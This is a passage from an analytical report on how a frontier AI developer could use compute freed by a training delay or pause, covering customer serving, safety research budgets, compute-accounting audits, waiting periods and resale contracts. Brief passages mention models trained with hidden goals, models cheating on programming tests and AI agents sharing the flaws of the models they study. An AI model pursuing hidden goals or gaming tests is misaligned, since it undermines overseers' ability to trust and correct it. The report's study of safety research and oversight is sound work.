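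Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was real. They suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the time and compute on post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that Amodei's statement was so public that someone inside the company would probably speak up if it were a cover for racing ahead.

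That reply would be stronger if Anthropic had promised to leave the machines idle or use them only for safety work. In the passage, Anthropic promises only to delay pretraining, so an employee who saw the chips running post-training would have no broken promise to report. Denain and Wu also note that reinforcement learning generally uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so post-training could take up a lot of machine time.

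The objection is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. To settle it, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic divided its compute among pretraining, post-training, experiments and inference before and during the delay. Knowing whether the next run was ready to start in November would also help, because delaying a run that was not ready frees no compute.

### How much time the delay may buy

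Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose almost half its lead in a six-week delay.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate how much postponing the run would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks that the run is postponed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

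The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Researchers can still test ideas during the six weeks, so the postponed run can start in January with better methods. This matters more if AI is already speeding up that research. Rijo reports that Anthropic said in its November 2 S-1 amendment that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

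The estimate of two to three days therefore applies to delaying a single run, and it can't be scaled up to a pause that also stops experiments. A developer that stopped all capability work for six weeks would lose the experiments' results as well as the run, and the effect could be many times larger.

The amount of capacity a safety measure frees is also a poor guide to how long it delays AI progress. Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. Lifland predicts that keeping this rule while AI increasingly automates its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Yet the rule might free almost no machines, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. It would gain more time than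 the pretraining delay partly because it applies to each new frontier model, while the pretraining delay happened once.

### The example developer's starting figures

The example developer divides its $70 billion of compute as follows, and all three shares are assumptions.

| Use | Share | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | $35.0 billion |
| Large training runs | 15% | $10.5 billion |
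| Experiments | 35% | $24.5 billion |

The even split between customers and everything else follows OpenAI's split in 2025. The 15% share for large runs is higher than the share OpenAI used for final runs in 2024 because it includes big trial runs and models that the developer never releases. Experiments include the researchers' own use of the company's models. For simplicity, the example treats all experiments as capability work and spreads the bill evenly over the year.

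If the developer delays its large runs for six weeks, it frees $70 billion × 15% × 6/52, or about $1.2 billion of capacity. If it stops all capability work for a year, it frees $70 billion × 50% × 1, or $35 billion. The next table gives the results for pauses of other lengths.

| Length of pause | Large training runs stop | All capability work stops |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $1.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
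| Three months | $2.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Six months | $5.3 billion | $17.5 billion |
| One year | $10.5 billion | $35.0 billion |

The six-week delay affects less than 2% of the annual bill, so the developer could pay for the idle machines without much strain. A year without capability work affects half the bill, so the developer would need to find other income or reduce what it owes.

Each percentage point of the developer's compute is worth $0.7 billion over a year. If the developer served customers with only a third of its compute, closer to Anthropic's split in the first half of 2026, a full year's pause would free about $47 billion of compute. If a tenth of its compute went to safety experiments that continued through the pause, the $35 billion estimate would fall to $28 billion. If large runs took only 7% of its compute, as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, the six-week delay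 would free about $0.6 billion.

The formula also applies the developer's average rate to every machine, which can hide large differences in price. About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion, went to short-term commitments. The company told investors that this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If a developer pays $2 per chip-hour under long contracts and $4 under short ones, $1.2 billion of freed capacity could be anywhere from 300 million to 600 million chip-hours, depending on which machines the pause leaves unused.

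## Moving the capacity to serving customers

A pausing developer can use its spare machines to answer more customer requests. How much this earns depends on how well machines used for training handle those requests and on how much more the customers would buy.

### Converting a training cluster

If a training run is under way, the developer first saves the model's state so that training can resume later. Thousands of chips train one model together, but a much smaller group, sometimes only eight, can hold a finished model and answer requests. The developer then divides the cluster into many such groups and runs a copy of the model on each.

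Each copy does two kinds of work, prefill and decode (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). In prefill, the chips process the customer's whole prompt at once, which resembles training and makes good use of their arithmetic power. In decode, they generate the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and memory read speed usually limits how fast they can do this.

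Suppose a group of chips can read 32 terabytes a second from memory and has to read 400 gigabytes of model weights for each token. It can then write at most 80 tokens a second for one customer, however fast it does arithmetic. Reading the weights once can produce a token for each of many customers, but each open conversation also takes up memory. The number of customers a copy of the model can serve therefore depends heavily on how much memory is left once the model is loaded.

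*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese company Ant Group. It gives the example of a 373-gigabyte model spread over eight chips, taking up about 47 gigabytes on each. A chip with 141 gigabytes of memory has 94 left for conversations, while the older Nvidia H100, with 80 gigabytes, has only 33. The H100 can still serve the model, but to far fewer people at a time.

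Serving customers wastes much of a training cluster's network. Training sends large amounts of data between chips, so designers build the network for volume. Decode sends small, frequent messages, for which Ma and Patterson point out that delay matters more than volume. The expensive links that join the whole cluster carry little traffic once each small group of chips works separately. During the conversion, the developer can still use these links to copy weights from one group to the next instead of loading every copy from storage, a method that *OServe* (2026) describes.

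The best training machines for serving customers are therefore recent ones with large, fast memory. Chips that compute quickly but have less memory suit smaller models or prefill, which often runs on separate servers anyway.

Software can be a bigger obstacle than hardware. A developer that already serves its models on the type of chip it trains on has little to rewrite. Anthropic is in this position with Amazon's Trainium chips. It names Amazon as its primary training provider and has committed to running its models on Trainium for the next decade. A developer that trains on one type of chip and serves on another has to adapt and test its serving software first, which could take longer than a six-week pause.

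Serving customers from a distant data center adds little delay to each request. A signal takes about 40 milliseconds to travel through optical fiber to a data center 4,000 kilometers away and back. Ant Group's stricter service target is a typical wait of under two seconds for the first token, and 40 milliseconds is 2% of that. The delay adds up for AI agents that make many requests in a row (200 requests would add eight seconds), but batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, can run almost anywhere.

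Once the software is ready, the switch is quick. Shi and colleagues report that a large model takes over four minutes to start from scratch, but only about four seconds if the machine already holds the weights in its ordinary memory.

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's AI company had built to train its own models. According to sensemaker's *Anthropic's compute week*, the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Anthropic expected to have them online within the month. A developer converting machines it already operates should need less time, because it doesn't have to take over an unfamiliar site.

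An unplanned move between suppliers can also be expensive. PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, estimates that leaving Colossus in an emergency would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfiguration and slower responses. That equals two and a half to four months of the original rent. Converting machines in place avoids most of this cost because the developer doesn't have to rent a second set of machines while it moves.

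### Would customers use it?

Anthropic was short of compute for much of 2026. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that he linked this growth to the "difficulties with compute" behind recent usage limits. When Anthropic announced the Colossus deal, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers and stopped lowering them at peak times for two plans, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*.

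That did not end the shortage. Nick Patience reports that in a November 2026 survey by Futurum, a technology research firm, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. These figures somewhat overstate the shortage of machines, because they also count limits set by customers' plans. A developer may keep those limits low to sell a more expensive plan, even when it has capacity to spare.

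Anthropic's spending is better evidence. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute despite the higher price. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

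But this doesn't prove that customers needed all those machines. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, so its own researchers probably caused part of the shortage. Pausing their work would ease the shortage even if Anthropic gained no new customers.

The developer could then save money by renting less short-term capacity. Anthropic spent about $2.3 billion on such capacity for every six weeks of the quarter, nearly twice the highest estimate above for the capacity that its pretraining delay freed. If its short-term contracts let it end the rentals in time, it could replace some of them with the machines reserved for the delayed run. Short-term machines cost more, so each one it gave up would save more than the average cost of the machine replacing it.

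Demand is also uneven, so a developer can be short of machines at busy times and have idle ones at others. Frontier developers rarely publish how busy their serving machines are, but Ant Group's figures for little-used models give an idea of how low use can fall. Over one week, on 1,100 chips whose models were receiving requests, about 38% of chip time could have gone to other work. Shi and colleagues call this an upper bound, and it assumes that a model can return to service within seconds. If restarting took four minutes, less than 8% would have been available. A popular model would leave much less idle time, but a developer that adds machines to meet its afternoon peak will still have some unused at night unless it can sell batch work.

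The shortage may not last. Anthropic intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. A pause in 2028 could free machines just as large amounts of new capacity arrive.

### The risks of selling older models

As a pause goes on, the developer's best model ages, and if rivals keep releasing new ones, customers have a growing reason to leave. Anthropic's third quarter is a mild example. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, after a rise of $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown to model quality, saying that users disliked several recent Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that use drops seasonally in the third quarter, so the cause is uncertain. Anthropic was still releasing models at the time, so a developer that released nothing for a year would be in a weaker position.

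More capacity could keep some customers from leaving. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collects complaints from heavy users who were moving to OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, partly because they kept hitting Claude's usage limits. These are anecdotes from an online forum, but they suggest that a pausing developer could partly offset the disadvantage of an older model by raising its usage limits.

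The developer may also have to charge less. gotnerfed's *Silent AI vendor changes, week ending 2026-11-15* (2026) records a 40% cost reduction with the launch of Claude Opus 5.5. When a new model is better and cheaper, sellers of older ones have to lower their prices or lose business. A developer that cut its prices by 40% would need to sell two-thirds more to earn the same revenue.

Whether the developer can still release finished models makes a large difference. If it pauses only training, it may have a model nearly ready for sale that could keep customers interested for months. If it also pauses releases, it can sell only the models it has already released. Anthropic delayed pretraining, and Amodei announced that it was also holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

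Customers can respond to all this much faster than the developer can change its compute contracts. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, only 15% of the compute payments due in the 12 months after September, and some of that revenue may arrive after those 12 months. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums. A developer that expected to pause could do the same with its freed capacity, accepting less income per token to get customers who can't leave immediately.

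### What the example developer can absorb

If the example developer delays its large training runs for six weeks, it frees $1.2 billion of capacity. It already spends about $4 billion on serving customers over the same period, so using all the freed machines would mean expanding that service by 30%.

The example assumes that customers use all the extra capacity, which is plausible in a market like that of late 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If use grew at the same pace and no other machines arrived, ordinary growth would take up nearly two-thirds of the extra capacity by the end of the six weeks. Higher usage limits and discounted batch work could take up the rest.

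The developer should offer this capacity on temporary terms, because it needs the machines back when training starts. Anthropic did this when it raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until September 14, 2026. It then replaced the temporary increase with a permanent one of 25%, so customers went from 150% of the old limit to 125%, a cut of about 17%. The AI Downside's *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) criticizes the company for presenting this as an increase. Higher limits also bring in no immediate revenue from subscribers who pay a flat fee, so the developer can use all of the capacity without earning enough to cover its cost.

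A one-year stop to all capability work is much harder to absorb because it frees $35 billion of capacity. The developer already uses that much to serve customers, so filling it would mean doubling that service. The example assumes that customers buy $10 billion worth at a price that just covers its cost, which leaves $25 billion without paying customers.

Forecasts of Anthropic's revenue show how uncertain the $10 billion is. Cape Fear Advisors projects $81.7 billion over the four quarters after September 2026 if growth slows, and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. These totals are 20% and 185% higher than four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level. If the example developer's customers increased their compute use in proportion, they would use about $7 billion of the freed capacity under the lower forecast and all of it under the higher one. Neither forecast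 assumes a year without new models, which is a reason to choose an estimate near the lower one.

The next table shows what happens if demand is weaker than the example assumes. If demand falls below its level at the start of the pause, some of the machines that already served customers also become idle.

| Demand over the year, $ billion of capacity | Freed capacity in paying use | Existing serving capacity left idle | Total without paying use |
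|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as assumed | 10.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Grows half as much | 5.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 0 | 35.0 |
| Falls 10% | 0 | 3.5 | 38.5 |
| Falls 30% | 0 | 10.5 | 45.5 |

The extra sales could also earn more than they cost. Kahn reports that Anthropic makes more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spends on compute. At a two-to-one ratio, the $10 billion of capacity would bring in $20 billion. New sales would probably earn less than that average, since the developer would have to offer discounts to make many of them.

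Losses in the existing business could easily outweigh this income. If the developer spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, its $70 billion compute bill would mean revenue of about $120 billion. Losing just over 8% of that revenue, through lower prices or departing customers, would cancel out the $10 billion it earned from the freed machines.

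## Moving the capacity to safety research and checking its use

After serving customers, the example developer still has $25 billion of freed capacity. It can give some of this to its safety researchers, who study whether models behave as intended and how to keep them from causing harm. The amount is limited by how much the researchers can use well. Outsiders can treat this use as evidence of a pause only if they can tell it apart from capability work.

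### How much compute safety research can use

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, either ahead of time for experiments or while a model is running, for example to monitor it. The table gives rough costs for the research that needs the most compute, using assumed task sizes. Training and interpretability costs are based on the earlier estimate of $346 million for a run like GPT-4.5's, but a run in late 2026 probably costs several times more.

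| Work | Assumed task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Record a model's internal activity on 1% as much text as it saw in pretraining | $1.2 million |
| Deliberately flawed models | Make 1,000 versions of a finished model, each with further training on 0.1% as much text | $346 million |
| Retraining for alignment | Train one model again from the start | $346 million |
| Large-scale evaluation | Run 300 million tasks at $5 each | $1.5 billion |
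| Automated safety researchers | Run 10,000 AI agents for a year at $5 an hour each | $438 million |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers run text through the model, record its internal activity and often train a second network to break that activity down into recognizable concepts. Running text through a model takes about a third of the computation needed to train the model on the same text. Training the second network takes additional computation, and researchers have to repeat much of the work for each new model.

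Researchers also train models to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, and test whether their methods can find it. Adding the flaw to a finished model costs little per version. But to learn how a flaw develops during pretraining, they need a full pretraining run each time. At the GPT-4.5 price, $5 billion would pay for about 14 runs.

Those full runs are a problem for a pausing developer because each one produces a new large model, and so does retraining a model from the start to improve its alignment. A developer that has stopped all large runs would have to limit itself to repeating the later stages of training, work on smaller models, or announce an exception.

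Evaluation can use the most compute because the worst behavior may be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, testers need about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $5 a task, that costs $1.5 million, or $1.5 billion if the behavior occurs once in 100 million tasks.

Proposals for how much compute should go to safety vary widely. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented breakdown of a developer's compute in which 4% goes to research that does little to advance capabilities. This rises to 11% in a second version, where the developer has moved compute away from capability work. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government require about 5% for safety at first and perhaps 25% later. For the example developer, these shares would cost:

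| Share of compute | Cost over a year |
|---|---|
| 4% | $2.8 billion |
| 5% | $3.5 billion |
| 11% | $7.7 billion |
| 25% | $17.5 billion |

The $5 billion that the example developer sets aside is about 7% of its compute. None of these shares measures how much compute researchers could use well.

### Why people may run short before chips

Suppose the example developer has 500 safety researchers. With $5 billion of compute, each would have $10 million for the year, enough to run about 570 chips continuously at $2 per chip-hour. Someone has to think of experiments worth running at that scale, write the code and interpret the results. A researcher who has been waiting for machines can start a larger experiment at once, but may not have a second one ready when the first finishes.

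A pause also frees people, and Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work around the time of its delay. Engineers who know how to run large training jobs could be very useful to a safety team, but they need time to learn the subject. A six-week pause might end before many of them finish a project.

AI agents could do some of the researchers' work, which would use a lot of compute. People would still need to check the agents' conclusions, though 10,000 agents could easily write more reports than 500 people could read. Checking would be especially important if the agents might share the flaws of the models they were studying.

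A pausing developer can use its chips for monitoring while its researchers plan experiments. Monitoring needs fewer new ideas than safety research because it grows with the number of customers. The developer can have a second model check each conversation for misuse, or use a larger model for checks that a small one already does. In Dean and Larsen's breakdown, these checks rise from 4% to 11% of compute when the developer moves machines away from capability work.

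### OpenAI's superalignment promise

A safety team can also run short of chips, as happened at OpenAI. In mid-2023 the company created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (Fortune, 2024).

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Goldman (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the promised compute. According to Quartz's summary of Fortune's reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

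These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. But in all of them, the team got far less than it expected.

The promise would have been hard to check even if OpenAI had meant to keep it. OpenAI didn't specify a number of chips. It could have meant a fifth of its mid-2023 machines for all four years, or a total equal to a fifth of one year's output from those machines, which averages about 5% a year over the four years. OpenAI could also have provided most of the compute in the last year and still kept the promise.

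The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount, and OpenAI's compute spending has since grown many times over, so a fifth of its 2023 compute would now be a small share of the total. A pausing developer can avoid these problems by promising a number of chip-hours on a named type of chip, with a monthly minimum and a published record of what the team received.

### Why calling it safety research doesn't settle the matter

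A safety team that gets its machines may still help the developer build more capable models, even without intending to. For example, a tool that catches a model cheating on programming tests makes the model more honest, but it also gives reinforcement learning a more accurate signal of which solutions work, so the next model may be a better programmer.

The kind of computing also doesn't show whether the capacity is being used for safety research, because much capability work is inference too. Models run inference when they attempt tasks in reinforcement learning, write synthetic data (artificial text or code for training other models) or run experiments as AI agents. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel.

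Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of a claim that technical checks might one day prove: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." A developer could truthfully make that claim during a pause while using inference to produce training data for its next model. The claim would be much stronger if it also covered who used the output and whether any of it later went into training.

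Even serving customers can contribute to capability work. In Dean and Larsen's breakdown, 19% of compute serves customers, including 2 percentage points for conversations that the developer later trains on. The AI Futures Project describes a less obvious route, where an outside company generates and filters data as a paying customer and then passes it back to the developer. It suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer conversations.

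Dean and Larsen make one of the two main proposals for separating safety from capability work. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes mislabeling harder, but a developer that followed it strictly would probably have to give up some useful safety research.

The AI Futures Project would instead require developers to publish the results of their safety research and, with some exceptions, the code. A developer could still make capability discoveries on those machines, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, the developer might keep its best production code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which could make the research less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with about 5% of the capacity, a share small enough to be tolerable even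 if all of it went to advancing capabilities.

### Compute accounts

An outsider checking how the capacity is used would start with a record of what every machine did. The United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future, using measurements such as operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. These measurements can show that a large cluster is busy, but not what the work is for.

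Dean and Larsen propose that developers fill this gap by logging every job. For research jobs, the log would record the owner, chips, time, code and data. The developer would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, have an independent auditor check the totals, and publish them, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects the developer classed as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

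Such a sample is good at catching large deceptions. If 10% of the compute labeled as safety research is really capability work, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 projects is mislabeled. If only 2% is mislabeled, the chance is 45% in one report and 84% over three. These figures assume that a reader would recognize capability work from its description, which may not hold because the developer writes the descriptions.

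The account also has to be complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates checking the machines that auditors can observe from making sure there are no others. The developer's contracts can help with the second task. If suppliers deliver $70 billion of compute in a year and the account covers only $60 billion, the auditor should ask about the other $10 billion. The comparison will be rough unless the auditor knows the price of each type of chip.

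Contracts won't reveal research that another company carries out on its own machines. Dean and Larsen worry most about this loophole and about mislabeled capability work. They believe their basic method isn't strong enough against a developer determined to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

If this means 6% of all compute, the error for the example developer would be $4.2 billion, almost as much as its entire $5 billion safety allocation. An account with that much error could show that most of the $35 billion had left capability work, but not that all of the $5 billion went to safety.

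### Limits on research compute

An account also makes it possible to set a limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a post accompanying the proposal of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI. The example developer uses half its compute for capability research, so the cap would free 35% of its compute, worth $24.5 billion over the year, and leave 15%, worth $10.5 billion, for that research.

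A limit on total research compute covers experiments that a limit on individual training runs would miss. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer could run thousands of smaller experiments that each stay below that number.

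Lifland argues for limiting research as well as training mainly because unused improvements build up while a training run is on hold, which he calls a software overhang. These improvements can make progress jump when training resumes, and someone can steal the methods before then.

But a percentage limit gets looser as the developer grows. If its compute quadruples in a year, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, more than the example developer used for capability work before the pause. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) lists a fixed limit as one option, such as 10% of what a company spends on compute at the end of 2026. Researchers could still find ways to do more with the same machines under a fixed limit.

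### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can investigate what logs don't record. They can read a project's code, ask its staff what they hope to learn and notice when a safety team's results are used in the next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares Amodei's version of the idea to bank supervision. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

The case for outside evaluators is that a developer controls what goes into its own reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

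A few evaluators can't follow every job in a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, so they need the compute account to know where to look. They may also miss machines they don't know about, or work done at another company. The public learns what they find only if their agreement lets them publish it. An evaluator who could publish a single figure each month, such as the share of compute going to capability work, would do more to show that a pause is real than one who could report only to the developer's board.

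### Waiting periods for new models

A waiting period limits which models a developer can use for research, but not how much compute it can use. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei may extend the wait.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer use each version of a model only for safety testing until a waiting period has passed. Outsiders need to know when that period began and whether anyone used the model too soon, so the developer would send an auditor a hash of each version. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights that changes if even one weight changes.

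The hash shows that a version existed by a certain date, and an auditor can check a model in use against the list. The hash doesn't show that the developer kept the model idle before then or registered every version. Checking both requires records from all of the developer's machines, which is why Lifland considers compute accounts necessary for waiting periods too. The exemption for safety work also raises the labeling problem again, because the newest model would be doing research that might improve its successor.

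For a national law, Amodei proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

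Waiting periods and compute limits work well together. A limit slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more as AI does more of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate limits as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. For a pausing developer, a limit frees a known amount of capacity, but a waiting period may free none.

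### The dispute over compute limits and capability thresholds

The AI Futures Project and Amodei agree on embedded evaluators and like the idea of waiting periods, but they disagree about what should make a developer slow down. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project wants to limit research compute now, whatever a developer's latest model can do.

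Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues against a closely related plan, under which a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, which is dangerous even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also doubts that anyone knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors might approve dangerous models on weak evidence.

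Another of Westover's concerns is theft. A developer can discover a powerful training method long before it builds a model that crosses a threshold, and a rival government could steal the method and use it. He also thinks other countries are more likely to believe a company that slows down today than one that promises to stop later.

The AI Futures Project's own *How to pace the US frontier* recognizes advantages in Amodei's approach. It describes a well-run system based on assessed risk as ideal, because developers would have a reason to choose safer methods and could move faster when they had good evidence of safety. It also admits that a constant limit on research compute provides most of the extra time while capabilities are relatively low, when that time is worth less. Amodei would add that slowing down too much could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that delay postpones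 AI's benefits.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well anyone can measure risk today. Thresholds avoid slowing down research that is still safe if auditors can reliably tell when a model is becoming dangerous. If they can't, a compute limit is cruder but much easier to check, since an auditor counts machine time and classifies projects instead of predicting what a model might do. Assuming they can't looks safer for now, because even Amodei says Anthropic's own alignment and security need more work before its next training run.

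Some proposals fall in between. IFP, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies that cross one to move compute and staff to other uses, such as inference and new applications.

The choice between a 15% limit and a threshold affects how well a developer can prepare for its compute bill. Under the limit, it knows months in advance how much capacity it will free and can look for customers or tenants. A threshold could stop its training at short notice, before it has found any, and it would still owe most of the bill.

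### The example developer's allocation

The example developer gives its safety researchers $5 billion worth of compute over the year and receives no revenue from their work. Customers use another $10 billion worth, which leaves $20 billion worth of the freed capacity without a use.

The developer would have owed the $5 billion even if the machines had stood idle, so the extra cost of using them is mostly salaries and, under some contracts, electricity. It also gives up the rent another company might have paid for them.

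The developer would do better to build up to this amount than to hand over all the machines on the first day. If the allocation rises evenly from zero over the first three months and then stays level, it must level off at about $5.7 billion a year to total $5 billion for the year. During those three months, the machines that the researchers aren't ready for could run monitoring or large evaluations, which need fewer people.

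## Reselling the capacity: permission, buyers and prices

After expanding its service to customers and supplying its safety researchers, the example developer still has $20 billion of freed capacity. Other companies might pay to use it, but the developer usually needs its supplier's permission to rent out the machines. The rent depends on market conditions and the type of chip.

### What the contracts allow

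Under the June 2026 version of the standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) Customer Agreement, a customer may not resell the cloud services or transfer the agreement, or any of its rights under it, without AWS's written consent. Any transfer without that consent is void. AWS can transfer its own side of the agreement without the customer's consent, for example in a merger.

AWS tightened its rules in July 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in a machine-written summary that AWS now prohibits customers from reselling On-Demand Capacity Reservations, which hold machines ready for them. AWS can cancel the purchase or shut the machines down if it suspects resale.

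Google's terms are similar. Customers may not "sell, resell, sublicense, transfer, or distribute the Services", according to a copy of its general cloud terms published by the technology reseller Insight. Microsoft and Oracle also restrict resale in their standard terms. Authorized resellers exist, but joining a supplier's partner program does not alone make a company one. Under AWS's program terms, for example, acceptance does not authorize new partners to resell.

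AWS allows some resale through its marketplace for Reserved Instances, which are commitments to pay for a type of machine for a fixed term. According to AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace*, only the standard kind qualifies, and at least a month of the term must remain. AWS also consents in advance to some transfers of a whole account to another company, subject to conditions. This could suit a developer selling a division, but a pausing developer still needs its account to serve customers, so it would first have to separate the machines it wanted to give up.

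Developers that spend billions of dollars on computing capacity negotiate their own contracts, which may allow subleases. Outsiders often can't check, because the contracts are private or partly redacted. Unless a filed contract shows otherwise, the safest assumption is that the developer needs the provider's permission to sublease.

Neoclouds have an extra reason to refuse an assignment. Lenders that financed their data centers based on a large developer's promise to pay may not accept a smaller company's promise instead. They should object less to a sublease, because the developer still owes the full amount.

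A ban on resale does not stop a developer from selling its own products. Anthropic, for instance, sells access to Claude on machines it rents from AWS. A pausing developer could probably also run other companies' models as a paid service, with buyers getting the models' output but not control of the machines. Giving each buyer full control of a group of chips would look much more like resale.

### Handing the capacity back

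The developer can also return the machines and let the supplier rent them out. This avoids the permission problem, and the supplier already has customers and a sales staff. The supplier may want the machines if capacity it expected from elsewhere is late, as some of Microsoft's capacity was in October 2026.

The developer may find it hard to get a share of the new rent. Suppose it hands back machines that cost it $1 billion a year, and the supplier rents them to someone else for $900 million a year. If the supplier has agreed to credit 80% of the new rent, the developer's bill falls by $720 million. If the contract follows the take-or-pay pattern used in energy contracts and gives no credit for the new rent, the developer still pays the full $1 billion, and the supplier collects $1.9 billion a year for the same machines.

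The developer should therefore agree on the credit with the supplier before it gives up the machines. The agreement also needs a rule for whose machines the supplier rents out first, because a supplier with unsold capacity of its own would rather rent that out and keep all of the rent.

### Keeping tenants apart

A developer that resells capacity must keep tenants from reaching its data, especially its model weights. It moves its files off the machines, erases the machines' storage and memory, reinstalls the low-level software that controls the hardware, and replaces passwords and keys. It then sets up the network so that no traffic can pass between the tenant's machines and its own. This is easier when the tenant takes a whole building rather than a few racks in a shared cluster.

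A developer that paused partly to protect its model weights, as Anthropic did, could put them at greater risk by giving outside customers access to a poorly isolated cluster.

The developer also takes on legal responsibility for its tenants. Under the AWS agreement, a customer is responsible for everything that happens in its account, including the actions of third parties. AWS can suspend the customer's access to all services if one of its users seriously breaches the agreement or creates a security risk. A tenant's misconduct could therefore shut down the machines on which the developer serves its own customers. A negotiated sublease should put the tenant in a separate account and limit any suspension to that account.

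### The US rule on Chinese customers

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that US law prevented them from buying. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that its export controls did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud.

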